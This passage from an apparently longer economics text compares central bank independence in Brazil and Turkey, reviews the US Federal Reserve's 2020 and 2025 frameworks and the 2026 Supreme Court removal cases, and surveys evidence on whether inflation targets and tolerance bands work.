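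After a breach in Brazil, the date of any further compulsory letter depends on the deadline the central bank set itself, so a cautious deadline is safer for the bank than an ambitious one. Britain's governor has to write again after three months, whatever deadline he gave. Brazil's bank partly makes up for the lack of a fixed date with its quarterly report, where it promised to update its explanation for as long as the breach lasted.

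Neither test gives the bank much reason to aim for 3% instead of just under 4.5%. Inflation was inside the band in eight of the 22 months in the table and was never lower than 3.81%. TNOnline's report describes 4.5% as the target the bank pursues. Similarly, the public in New Zealand came to treat the 2% ceiling as the target in the 1990s.

The change probably did not affect interest rates. When the decree came out, Schwartsman, Pinotti and Brandao (2024) argued in *Much Ado About Nothing* that it should not alter the central bank's conduct or the path of the Selic. The evidence so far supports them, since the bank was raising rates steeply as the new system took effect. But one episode cannot settle the question, because the bank might have raised rates even more under the old rule.

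### Brazil's fixed terms

Complementary Law 179 of February 2021 gave the governor and eight other directors of Brazil's central bank four-year terms, renewable once. The terms are staggered, and the governor's begins in the third year of a presidential term, so a new president spends the first two years with a governor appointed by the previous one. A president can dismiss a director early for a criminal conviction or an illness that prevents the director from working. A president can also dismiss a director for proven and recurrent poor performance in meeting the bank's objectives, but only if the National Monetary Council proposes it and an absolute majority of the Senate approves. As in US law, a disagreement about interest rates is not sufficient grounds for dismissal.

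Lula was the first president to face this. When he took office in January 2023, the Selic was 13.75% and the governor was Roberto Campos Neto, whom Jair Bolsonaro, Lula's predecessor and opponent, had chosen. Lula attacked Campos Neto repeatedly but could not remove him. The government could change the target he was judged against, but it had to wait for his term to end before replacing him. Haddad said in 2023 that the continuous target would begin only in 2025 because Campos Neto's term ended then, according to Máximo (2023).

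Fixed terms delay a government's influence without removing it. From January 2025 Lula's appointees held seven of the nine seats. Investors worried that one of them, Galípolo, Haddad's former deputy at the finance ministry, would be lenient. But the committee raised the Selic by a further 2.75 points in his first six months, to its highest level in almost twenty years.

Brazil's three-year notice period also protects the target itself. In November 2026 Galípolo said there was "zero" discussion within the government of changing the target (Folha de Pernambuco's *Galípolo* (2026)). If the government had decided to change it then, the new target could not have applied before late 2029. A British Chancellor could change the target in the next yearly remit.

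### Turkey: five governors gone in five years

The 2001 reform had given Turkey's governor a five-year term too, and allowed early removal only on narrow grounds. In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, the government removed that protection by decree and gave the president the power to appoint the governor. Erdoğan has long said that high interest rates cause inflation, whereas nearly all economists believe they reduce it.

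The table lists every governor who left after that, with the policy rate and the latest published inflation figure on the day.

| Governor | Departure | Policy rate | Inflation | What the successor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | Removed, 6 July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% | Cut to 19.75% within three weeks and to 8.25% by May 2020 |
| Murat Uysal | Removed, 7 November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% | Raised to 15% within two weeks |
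| Naci Ağbal | Removed, 20 March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% | Held until September, then cut to 14% by December |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Replaced, 9 June 2023 | 8.5% | 39.6% | Raised to 15% that month and to 45% by January 2024 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | Resigned, 2 February 2024 | 45% | 64.8% | Raised to 50% in March 2024 |

Turkey's central bank governors left for different reasons. Erdoğan said openly that he had told Çetinkaya to cut rates and that Çetinkaya had not done it. Uysal did cut rates, but lost his job as the lira collapsed. Ağbal's removal is the clearest case of political interference, because it came two days after he raised the rate by two percentage points. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened. Kavcıoğlu left when Erdoğan changed course after winning the 2023 election, and became head of the banking regulator. Erkan said she was resigning to protect her family from a press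 campaign.

In October 2021 Erdoğan also removed two deputy governors and another member of the committee, a week before it cut the interest rate by two percentage points.

Inflation was 19.6% when the cuts began that September. The lira lost about 44% of its value against the dollar over 2021, which made imports more expensive, and inflation ended the year at 36.1%. Energy prices jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most central banks raised rates that year, but Turkey's resumed cutting in August. When inflation reached 85.5% in October, the bank's policy rate was 10.5%, and the bank cut it to 9% the next month.

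The bank kept writing its yearly letters throughout. A different governor was responsible for each of the letters about 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Uysal and Ağbal each had to explain a year when a predecessor had been in charge for more than half of it. In January 2021 Ağbal had to explain inflation of 14.6% and promised to keep policy tight until inflation was falling for good. Erdoğan removed him about two months later, and his successor dropped the policy within the year.

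In his explanations for 2021 and 2022, Kavcıoğlu emphasized the exchange rate, import and energy prices, and supply problems. These all raised prices, but he presented the lira's fall as an outside shock when it was largely the result of the bank cutting rates while inflation rose. Throughout 2022, the committee's statements also attributed inflation partly to price-setting that economic fundamentals did not support.

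Under Fatih Karahan, who replaced Erkan, the bank kept the rate at 50% until December 2024 and then lowered it, with one increase in April 2025 after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off another run on the lira. In August 2025 it added interim targets of 24% for the end of that year, 16% for 2026 and 9% for 2027, while keeping 5% as the eventual goal. Inflation ended 2025 at 30.9%, almost seven points above the first interim target. The bank cut the rate to 37% in January 2026.

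### What the pair suggests

The year-end figures show how far apart the two banks' responses were.

| Year | Brazil: inflation | Brazil: policy rate | Turkey: inflation | Turkey: policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 11.8% | 12% |
| 2020 | 4.5% | 2% | 14.6% | 17% |
| 2021 | 10.1% | 9.25% | 36.1% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.8% | 13.75% | 64.3% | 9% |
| 2023 | 4.6% | 11.75% | 64.8% | 42.5% |
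| 2024 | 4.8% | 12.25% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 15% | 30.9% | 38% |

The duty to explain was much more useful in Brazil than in Turkey, plausibly because Brazil's governor had more secure tenure. A letter after a missed target contains a plan, which is useful only if its author can stay to carry it out. Investors reading Ağbal's promise in January 2021 had to consider whether Erdoğan would let him keep it, and Erdoğan dismissed him that March.

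Tenure also affects what an official can safely write. Galípolo told Haddad that doubts about the government's budget had weakened the real. A Turkish governor who wrote that the president's demands were driving inflation would have had good reason to expect dismissal. Turkey's explanations were therefore least informative in the years when political pressure was the main thing they needed to explain.

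In Mishkin and Westelius's terms, the band carried the wrong penalty, because a Turkish governor who missed the target had to write a letter, while one who raised interest rates could lose his job. Under those incentives, even a well-designed band would push policy in the wrong direction. They concluded that a band needs a central bank that already has considerable protection from politics.

Brazil's directors can raise rates without fear of dismissal, but this has not anchored inflation expectations at the 3% target. In November 2026 professional forecasters expected inflation of 5.12% in 2027 and 4% in both 2028 and 2029.

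Comparing two countries cannot prove that tenure explains the difference in inflation, partly because much else differed, including their budgets and currencies. Brazil's government debt was roughly twice Turkey's as a share of GDP in 2021, which ought to have made inflation harder to control in Brazil. But Brazil had large foreign currency reserves, while Turkey's were small and Turkish savers kept more than half of their bank deposits in foreign currency. A fall in the lira therefore raised prices quickly, and Turkey would probably have had higher inflation than Brazil in 2022 under almost any governor.

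The dates do not fit neatly either. Brazil had targeted inflation for more than twenty years before its directors had fixed terms, and for most of that time presidents left the bank alone out of custom. The bank began raising the Selic in March 2021, weeks after the law that set those terms, because inflation was already climbing. Turkey had written protection until 2018. The more relevant difference may be how hard the protection is to undo, since changing Brazil's law takes an absolute majority in both houses of Congress.

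The most difficult problem is that weak tenure and bad policy may both come from the same preference, since a president who wants low interest rates whatever happens to inflation will also want governors he can dismiss. Turkey's turnaround in 2023 supports this explanation. The policy rate rose from 8.5% to 50% in nine months because Erdoğan had changed his mind, with no new protection for the governor.

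## The United States: constrained discretion without a band or a letter

American presidents have often wanted lower interest rates, but until August 2025 none had tried to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Fed has more control over its goal than the central banks of New Zealand, Britain, Brazil or Turkey. It chose its own inflation target, no rule defines what counts as missing it, and the Fed does not have to explain a miss in a letter.

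### A goal in words and a number from the Fed

Congress has set the Fed's goals, chiefly stable prices and maximum employment, without giving numbers for them. In January 2012, when Ben Bernanke was chair, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, announced that it would aim for inflation of 2% a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers a broad range of what households buy. The announcement put a number on the commitment to low and stable inflation that Bernanke had called for in 2003.

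The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) sets out the current policy in a single page. In it, the committee calls 2% inflation its "judgment" of the rate that best fits the mandate, but gives no margin around the figure and no deadline for returning to it. The statement sets no number for employment, because the maximum level can't be measured directly and changes for reasons that have little to do with monetary policy. If the two goals conflict, the committee promises a "balanced approach" without saying how much weight each goal gets. In Harrison and Waldron's terms, the British government's contract with the Bank of England leaves this relative weight, λ, unspecified, and Congress leaves the inflation target unspecified as well.

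Federal law requires the Fed's chair to testify before committees of both houses of Congress twice a year, and the Fed publishes a monetary policy report each time. Legislators can ask follow-up questions, which a British Chancellor does not do when replying to a letter. But the hearings take place whether inflation is 2% or 7%, and the law sets no list of things the chair must explain.

The rate-setting committee's twelve voting members are seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. The US president appoints the governors to staggered 14-year terms with the Senate's approval, and can remove them only "for cause". The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress cannot put pressure on it through yearly funding.

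### Can a central bank constrain itself?

The Fed has constrained discretion by the definition used so far, because it is free to choose its policy and has publicly committed to a goal. The definition does not require somebody else to choose the goal. In the models of delegation, though, the legislature sets the limit, and a limit may not mean much if the agent can rewrite it.

The model of Athey and colleagues suggests that when an inflation cap is fixed matters more than who writes it. The central bank in the model shares society's goals, so before workers settle their wages it would choose the same cap as the legislature. In the worked example with a temptation of 0.75, that cap is 2.5%. Once wages are settled, a bank that sees a reason for high inflation would want as much as 3.5%. A cap that the bank wrote itself would therefore be useless if the bank could change it after wages were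 settled, but otherwise it would work as well as the legislature's.

The Fed can change its target at any time. It reviews its statement every January, and the August 2025 revision took effect the day the committee announced it. Brazil's government, by contrast, must wait at least 36 months before a new target applies. The Fed's commitment to 2% therefore depends on its reputation and the embarrassment of publicly abandoning the figure. These have been enough to keep the target at 2% since 2012, including in 2022, when a higher target would have made the Fed's record look better.

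Setting its own inflation target also protects the Fed from politicians, because a president who wanted a higher target would have to persuade the committee or get Congress to pass a law. This is a considerable advantage if Mishkin is right that the temptation to inflate comes mainly from politicians, but it doesn't prevent the committee's own mistakes.

The committee has also changed the meaning of the target without changing the number, as the three main versions of the statement show.

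| | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation goal | 2% | 2% on average over time | 2% |
| After inflation has been too low | Return to 2% | Aim moderately above 2% for some time | Return to 2% |
| Employment | Reduce deviations from the maximum | Reduce shortfalls from the maximum | Employment may exceed estimates of the maximum without necessarily endangering price stability |

### Making up for low inflation

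The 2020 strategy was a response to the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Fed's main interest rate was stuck near zero for seven years and inflation was usually below 2%. A central bank that cannot cut its rate further can still encourage spending by persuading people that inflation will be higher, because the real cost of borrowing is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If people expect inflation to fall short of 2% in every recession and never to exceed it afterwards, they will expect it to average less than 2%, and the bank will have less room to fight the next recession.

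In August 2020 the committee therefore said that after periods of persistently low inflation it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. Waki and colleagues analyze this kind of promise, which the bank may no longer want to keep after the slump ends.

The committee did not say over what period inflation should average 2%. Suppose inflation has been 1.5% for four years, leaving prices about 2% lower than they would have been on target. The statement allowed the Fed to make up the difference in two years with 3% inflation or in eight years with 2.25%. Richard Clarida, the Fed vice chair who led the work on the strategy, explained that average inflation would affect only the decision about when to start raising interest rates from zero, after which the Fed would go back to ordinary inflation targeting.

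In September 2020 the committee made a more specific promise. It said it expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% until employment had reached its maximum level, inflation had risen to 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Such announcements about future interest rates are called forward guidance. In December the committee also promised to keep buying at least $120 billion of government and mortgage bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" toward its goals. Both promises included a clause that would have let the committee change course if new risks appeared, but it never used the clause.

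Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, reached 5% by October and peaked at 6.8% in June 2022, according to the first official estimates. The committee did not raise its interest rate until March 2022. By then unemployment was below 4%, and inflation without food and energy was above 5%, as Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* acknowledges. The committee then raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months.

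Britain's rule would have required the Fed to write to Congress or the president about April 2021, when inflation passed 3%, eleven months before the first rate increase. The letter would have had to say when the committee expected inflation to return to 2%. Writing it might not have changed policy, since the Bank of England was writing such letters that autumn and British inflation kept rising.

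### Did the strategy delay the response?

Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, studied the committee's statements and minutes, the Fed's reports, and speeches by its leaders from 2020 to 2022. They concluded that the average inflation target, the best-known part of the strategy, made little difference. By May 2021 inflation had averaged 3.8% since the committee adopted the strategy, so there was no shortfall to make up. Even counting from February 2020, before the pandemic, the average was 2.6%. Officials expected inflation to fall back toward 2% from above, with the median forecast in June 2021 slightly over 2% for 2022 and 2023.

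The promise to respond only to shortfalls of employment did not matter either, they found, because officials thought employment was still below its maximum when inflation took off. The greater emphasis on employment did matter. The committee had described maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal", and its guidance required employment to reach that level before interest rates could rise, however high inflation was. Previously it had traded the two goals off against each other. It had also become reluctant to act on forecasts. By the autumn of 2021 officials believed inflation was above the level their guidance required and the economy would soon reach maximum employment, but they waited until it did.

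Other researchers think the average target did harm. Eggertsson and Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, concluded in *The inflation surge of the 2020s* that the strategy was biased toward higher inflation and that forward guidance contributed to the surge. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated that the Fed set interest rates in response to current inflation before 2020, but seemed to respond to average inflation afterwards. In their model, this delays the response to a large rise in demand.

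The statistical evidence is hard to interpret because it comes from a single episode, in which the committee would have raised interest rates late whether it was watching average inflation or waiting for full employment. The documents are better evidence of what officials were thinking, although they may not always give their real reasons in public. Romer and Romer's argument about the averages is also hard to rebut, because average inflation was already well above 2% by the middle of 2021 and so was not a reason to wait until March 2022 to raise rates.

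The main defense of the strategy is that central banks without one like it were also slow. Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman (2025), in *Pandemic and War Inflation*, found that central banks around the world raised interest rates at similar times despite their different mandates. Their calculations suggest that shortages and sudden shifts in relative prices caused most of the surge, and that keeping inflation near target would have seriously harmed employment. Private forecasters and international organizations also expected inflation to fall faster than it did.

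This is good evidence that most of the inflation would have happened under any strategy, but weaker evidence that the Fed's timing was right. Lipińska and colleagues also report that inflation rose earlier in the United States than elsewhere, probably because the economy reopened sooner and the government spent more, with support worth nearly 25% of GDP. If the Fed responded at the same time as other central banks, it therefore waited longer after inflation rose. Lipińska and colleagues acknowledge that economists still disagree about whether supply or demand was the main cause of the inflation.

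The 2020 strategy shows that a central bank can bind itself, since officials felt bound by their guidance, according to Romer and Romer. But the guidance restricted interest rates, which the Fed controls, and put no upper limit on inflation. It kept policy loose when policy needed to tighten, just as the Swiss central bank's money target let inflation rise in the late 1980s. The Fed had written its promise for a low-inflation economy, and the clause for exceptions did not help because the committee itself had to decide that the promise no longer made sense.

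### The revision of August 2025

The Fed reviews its strategy roughly every five years. The 2025 review included public events around the country, a research conference and discussions at five meetings of the committee, which approved the new statement unanimously. Jerome Powell, then the chair, explained the changes in a speech at Jackson Hole, *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (Powell, 2025). He said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had "proved irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. The committee dropped its promise to make up for low inflation, the word "shortfalls" and the passages that treated near-zero interest rates as normal. It also promised to act forcefully to keep long-run inflation expectations at 2%.

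Romer and Romer had asked for somewhat different changes. They thought that making up for low inflation was sensible when interest rates had been stuck at zero, and wanted the committee to limit the promise to that case. They were more concerned that the Fed stop aiming for a very strong labor market and act on forecasts. The new statement still allows employment to run above the committee's estimates of the maximum. Powell said in the speech that the Fed would probably act early if a tight labor market threatened price stability, but the committee did not put this in the statement.

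Powell also described the problem more gently than outside researchers had. He said that the old wording had "complicated communications" and that people had not always understood "shortfalls" as the committee intended. Romer and Romer made a more serious criticism, finding that the guidance had influenced the committee's own decisions. The Fed invited outside advice and used some of it, but the committee that had made the decisions also wrote the official account of what went wrong. Don Brash, by contrast, was subject to review by directors who did not set interest rates.

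### Kevin Warsh and the end of forward guidance

Kevin Warsh replaced Powell on 22 May 2026. Donald Trump had nominated him in January, after Warsh had spent much of the previous year calling for lower interest rates. By the time he took over, war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and inflation reached 4.2% in May, its highest for three years.

Warsh has promised to bring inflation back to 2%. At a conference in Portugal on 1 July, he said that anybody who thought the Fed would be comfortable with more than that would be disappointed, but he declined to say how or when the Fed would reach 2%. The Spokesman-Review's *Fed's Warsh vows to 'disappoint' anyone who thinks he will tolerate inflation above 2%* reports that he also refused to discuss future interest rates, the risks the committee was weighing, or his view of economic growth. He argued that markets and the economy work best when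 people make their own judgments from what is happening in the real economy.

Warsh has also stopped providing a forecast. Before some meetings, the committee's 19 participants, including the regional presidents who are not voting that year, submit projections for the economy and interest rates. In June, Warsh submitted none. Of the other 18, nine expected to raise rates in 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026).

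The experience of 2021 supports his refusal to promise future interest rates. A committee that hasn't promised to keep rates low is free to raise them when inflation surprises it. His point about markets also has some merit. The Fed uses bond prices to learn what investors expect, and it learns little if investors are only repeating what the Fed has told them.

The chair can describe the outlook, and how the committee would respond if it changed, without giving forward guidance or promising any particular interest rate. Mishkin recommends this, and Norges Bank does it with its scenarios. It matters more in the United States than in most countries, because the Fed does not have to write a letter explaining a miss. With inflation at 4.2%, Warsh promised the public that it would come down but gave them no way to check progress until it did.

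Less explanation also makes political pressure harder to detect. Trump chose Warsh and wants lower interest rates. If the committee cut rates while inflation was above 4%, a published forecast would help outsiders judge whether it had good economic reasons. So far Warsh has leaned toward higher rates, and in early July traders saw a 70% chance that the Fed would raise them in September.

In its current statement, adopted before Warsh arrived, the committee promises to explain its decisions "as clearly as possible" because clarity improves accountability. Warsh has not clearly broken this promise, since it concerns decisions already taken and the other participants still publish their projections. But its effect depends heavily on the chair, who speaks for the committee after each meeting and in Congress. He could change how much the Fed explains without a vote on the statement.

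### Why the Supreme Court treated the Fed differently

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom Trump had tried to dismiss. One ruling weakened the independence of most federal regulators, and the other protected the Fed's.

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who write and enforce rules on his behalf must answer to him,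 and he must be able to remove them. They left open whether the Fed is an exception.

In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Trump called on social media for her to resign, and five days later announced that he was dismissing her. A district court ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place.

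The decision rests on procedure. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post gave her none of these. But the majority also rejected the government's claims that courts could not review the president's reasons and that almost any concern about a governor's integrity would justify removal. It said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether the president really wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, governors would know that any past misstep could get them removed, and this would affect how they voted.

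The majority's explanation for treating the Fed differently is mostly historical. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton had argued that a bank under public direction would lose credit if people merely suspected the government of manipulating it. Roberts saw the Fed as part of this tradition. He also pointed to its unusual structure, with its own budget and privately owned regional banks whose representatives help set interest rates.

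Part of the argument is economic and close to Mishkin's view of political pressure. The majority added that the Fed must also appear independent, because mere suspicion of government control could defeat its goals. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, argued that leaving the Fed's status uncertain after *Slaughter* could cause turmoil in the American and world economies.

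Justice Clarence Thomas attacked the historical argument in his dissent. He wrote that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the people who designed the Fed modeled it on European central banks because they thought the American tradition was defective. Today the Fed's board writes rules for banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for reporting violations, and can ban people from the industry. These powers look much like those of the Federal Trade Commission.

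Thomas makes the stronger argument about how the institutions compare. Roberts replied that the tradition can change, and that the principle of keeping monetary policy out of politics is what matters. Law Dork, a legal news site, argued that Roberts needed this principle to stop his reasoning in *Cook* from undoing his decision in *Slaughter*. That is difficult, because other regulators also face pressure to trade long-term safety for short-term popularity. The majority in *Slaughter* rejected a rule that would let Congress protect officials from removal whenever it had a reasonable case for doing so. A new agency, such as an AI regulator, would have neither the Fed's history nor its exemption.

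The exemption also has limits. In a footnote, the majority declined to say that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy. The ruling also doesn't guarantee that Cook will keep her job, since Trump may try again to remove her if he follows the proper procedure. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reported that he responded to the decision by promising "appropriate action immediately".

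The majority also did not accept Cook's argument that conduct before taking office can never be grounds for removal. A president who wants a vacancy at the Fed can therefore still search a governor's past for misconduct, although he would have to show a court that it was serious. Brazil's law is stricter because it requires a criminal conviction.

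## What comparisons across countries show about targets and bands

In the 1990s, inflation was low and fairly stable in New Zealand, Britain and Sweden, which had inflation targets, and also in the United States and several countries preparing to join the euro, which did not. Economists have compared the two groups to find out how much the targets contributed, and more recently have compared different forms of target.

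### Did targets lower inflation?

*Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2004) compared 20 rich countries. Seven of them (Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, New Zealand, Spain and Sweden) had adopted an inflation target before 1999. For each of the seven, Ball and Sheridan calculated average inflation from 1985 until the target took effect, and from then until 2001, or 1998 for Finland and Spain, which joined the euro. The other thirteen countries had no adoption date, so Ball and Sheridan split their records in the third quarter of 1993, the average start date of the seven targets.

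Average inflation fell from 5.84% to 1.88% in the seven countries with targets, and from 3.72% to 1.95% in the other thirteen. The fall was 2.2 percentage points larger in the countries with targets, a statistically significant difference.

But the countries with targets had started with higher inflation, which is often why they wanted a new system. A country's inflation over a few years depends partly on lasting features of the country and partly on temporary bad luck. If inflation is unusually high in one period, it will probably be lower in the next, whatever the government does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan illustrate it with a baseball consultant who tells hitters to sleep next to their bats. Only the weakest hitters try it, and their averages then improve more than everybody else's, so the advice appears to work.

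To allow for this, they added each country's starting inflation to the comparison:

change in inflation = a + b × D + c × (starting inflation)

Here D is 1 for a country that adopted a target and 0 for the others, so b measures the effect of the target. Adding the last term shrinks b from −2.2 to −0.55 and raises the share of the variation between countries that the equation explains from about 20% to 90%. The value of c is −0.78, so each extra point of starting inflation went with a further fall of 0.78 points. On these figures, a country that began at 5.84% would have cut inflation by about 3.4 points without a target, and the seven countries with targets cut it by 4.

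New Zealand and Portugal show the same thing on a small scale. Inflation averaged just over 10% in both before the change, then fell to 1.9% in New Zealand and 3.5% in Portugal, which had no inflation target but was trying to qualify for the euro.

Ball and Sheridan found the same pattern in how much inflation varied, how long shocks to it lasted, and long-term interest rates. Economies became steadier almost everywhere. In countries without targets, a 10% rise in the relative price of commodities once added about 0.5 percentage points to inflation, but by the 1990s it added less than 0.1.

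The estimated effect on average inflation is imprecise, though. With a standard error of 0.35, it is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 1.3 points to a slight harm. Expectations moved in the direction that supporters of targets had predicted. Before the change, a one-point rise in inflation raised official forecasts for the following year by 0.71 points in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 0.43 in countries with a target and 0.66 in those without, but in a sample this small that difference could be chance. The study is good evidence against a benefit of two points or more, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

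### The problem of self-selection

Mark Gertler, in a comment published with Ball and Sheridan's paper, accepted their criticism of earlier work but rejected their conclusion. If high inflation drives countries to adopt a target, and the target then brings inflation down, the whole fall will appear in the equation to come from the high starting point, because starting inflation and adoption are so closely linked. To separate the two effects, an economist would need countries that began with similar inflation but made different choices about adopting a target for unrelated reasons, and there were very few of them.

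Gertler also doubted that the thirteen really differed from the countries with targets. Eight were preparing to join the euro, whose central bank would have a numerical goal for inflation. The Federal Reserve had behaved under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan much as if it had a target. Norway kept its currency stable against that of Sweden, which had a target. At the conference where Ball and Sheridan presented the paper, Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, added that countries had often made their central banks more independent when they adopted a target, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

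Mishkin (2005), in *The Inflation Targeting Debate*, cited research by Marianne Hyvonen that found no general tendency for countries' inflation rates to converge before the 1990s. If she is right, regression to the mean would not have produced the improvement by itself, and policy must have changed in that decade. Mishkin thought that central banks had begun to take price stability more seriously and that targets were one way of doing so. This is a good answer to the charge that the improvement was an illusion. His explanation also implies that a country could improve without an inflation target, as he said Germany did with money targets and the United States did by relying on Greenspan.

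Mishkin then returned to the question with a larger sample. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel (2007), in *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?*, used quarterly figures from 1989 to 2004 for 21 countries with targets, thirteen of them emerging economies, and for 13 rich countries without. They tried to deal with self-selection by replacing each country's actual choice with a prediction, based on whether it already had a target in the previous quarter and on its inflation before adoption. This is only a partial remedy, since a country's past inflation can affect its later inflation directly. The results depended on the comparison:

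| Countries with targets compared with | Long-run effect on yearly inflation |
|---|---|
| Their own past and the countries without targets | −4.8 points |
| Their own past only | −5.0 points |
| The countries without targets only | No significant difference |

The comparison with a country's own past is vulnerable to Kohn's objection, because it attributes the effects of every other reform in the same years to the target. The comparison with countries that never had a target is a harsh test, because Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel measured Brazil and the Philippines against the best-run economies they could find.

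Emerging economies gained most, with inflation about 7 percentage points lower in the long run than predicted from their own record. Rich countries with targets had inflation about 1.1 points lower than rich countries without, and the evidence for even that is weak. Two other studies that Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel describe made fairer comparisons. The International Monetary Fund found that inflation was 4.8 points lower in 13 developing countries with targets than in 22 without. Marco Vega and Diego Winkelried matched 23 rich and developing countries that had targets to similar ones among 86 that did not, and estimated that targets lowered inflation by 2.6 to 4.8 points.

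Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel also asked how much of the greater stability came from better decisions. They estimated the smallest swings in inflation and output that a central bank could have achieved given the shocks of the time, and attributed any swings beyond that to policy. In emerging economies, better policy accounted for about 43% of the improvement after adoption, and smaller shocks for the rest. In rich countries, with or without targets, policy got slightly worse by this measure, so smaller shocks account for more than the whole improvement.

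So an inflation target probably helped countries with a poor record on inflation, and made little measurable difference to rich countries in the calm years before 2005. Economists are unlikely to get a much better test, because few countries without a target are left to compare with. *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?* (Ehrmann, 2021) cites a count by the economist Andrew Rose in which 35 of the 36 OECD members had some version of inflation targeting by 2020.

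### Whether a band weakens a target or protects it

Countries with inflation targets set them in three main ways. Norway has a point target of 2%. Brazil has a point target with a tolerance band, 3% plus or minus 1.5 points. Australia has a target range of 2 to 3%, and inflation anywhere in that range counts as success. These categories overlap somewhat, since New Zealand's range of 1 to 3% with a focus on 2% is hard to distinguish from a point target with a band.

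Critics of bands and ranges worry that they weaken the target. A bank with a range of 1 to 3% can plan for 1.5% or 2.8% and claim to be on course either way, so people setting wages and prices learn less about where inflation will be in two years. The worry about point targets is that no central bank can hold inflation at exactly 2%, so the target is nearly always missed and people may come to see the bank as failing. With a band, people know in advance which misses are normal.

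Ehrmann also describes Jeremy Stein's 1989 argument for vagueness. If a central bank is tempted to surprise people, they won't believe a precise announcement, because they know the bank has a reason to mislead them. The bank has less to gain from misstating a range, so in Stein's model announcing a range tells people more than announcing a number.

The same interval can mean quite different things. Four Federal Reserve economists, Chung, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations Regarding Inflation Ranges*, distinguished three kinds while the Fed was reviewing its strategy:

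- An uncertainty range tells the public how far inflation is likely to stray through no fault of the bank, which still aims for the middle.
- An operational range sets out how far the bank may deliberately depart from its target. A bank might aim for 2.5% for a time after a long spell of low inflation.
- An indifference range is one within which the bank does not react to inflation at all.

Chung and colleagues simulated an indifference range in the Fed's main model of the American economy and found that long-run expectations could drift inside it, because nothing pulled them back to the middle. A bank that uses a range only to admit uncertainty can have the same problem because, as the Banque de France has pointed out, people may mistake it for an indifference range. In a January 2020 memo, Chung and colleagues had also warned the Fed's rate-setting committee that a range focuses public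 attention on the size of misses and may distract from other aspects of inflation. New Zealand's experience in 1995 supports this, since a miss of 0.2 points led to a formal review of the governor. The Fed did not adopt a range, but the strategy it announced that August let it aim above 2% for a while, much like an operational range without stated edges.

### What forecasters do under each form

Ehrmann, an economist at the European Central Bank, tested the two worries against each other. He took ten rich and ten emerging economies, from three years before each adopted its target until February 2020, and used monthly surveys of professional forecasters. His main test asks how closely forecasts follow the latest inflation figure:

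expected inflation next year = a + b × latest inflation

b is zero if people trust the target completely, because they then learn nothing about next year from a bad month, and close to 1 if they have no faith in it. Ehrmann left out the early years when many countries were still bringing inflation down to the target.

When inflation rose by a point, forecasts for the following year rose by b points. Before the targets, b was about 0.64, and afterwards 0.40. It was 0.45 in countries with point targets, 0.41 in those with tolerance bands and 0.22 in those with ranges. Forecasts therefore rose about half as much under a range as under a point target, the reverse of what critics of ranges predicted.

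Self-selection is a possible explanation here too. The emerging economies that chose ranges may have done well because their expectations were already steadier than the others'. The rich countries that chose ranges, by contrast, began with forecasts that followed inflation more closely than elsewhere and ended with forecasts that followed it least. Regression to the mean could have brought them back to the average, but it would not normally carry them past it.

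The forms of target differed more when inflation was off target. Ehrmann looked separately at periods in which inflation had been outside the band, or more than a point from a point target, for at least six of the previous twelve months. In rich countries with point targets, forecasts then followed inflation about 65% more closely than when it was near the target. With a range or a band, the link barely changed or became weaker. Forecasters seem to have been more forgiving of misses when the central bank had announced a margin.

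Ehrmann also measured how much forecasters disagreed, since they would all give the same answer if they fully trusted the target. Disagreement was generally lowest under tolerance bands. It was by far the highest in emerging economies with target ranges, where it also rose most when inflation left the range. This may be because a government that describes 2 to 4% inflation as success has more trouble explaining 5%.

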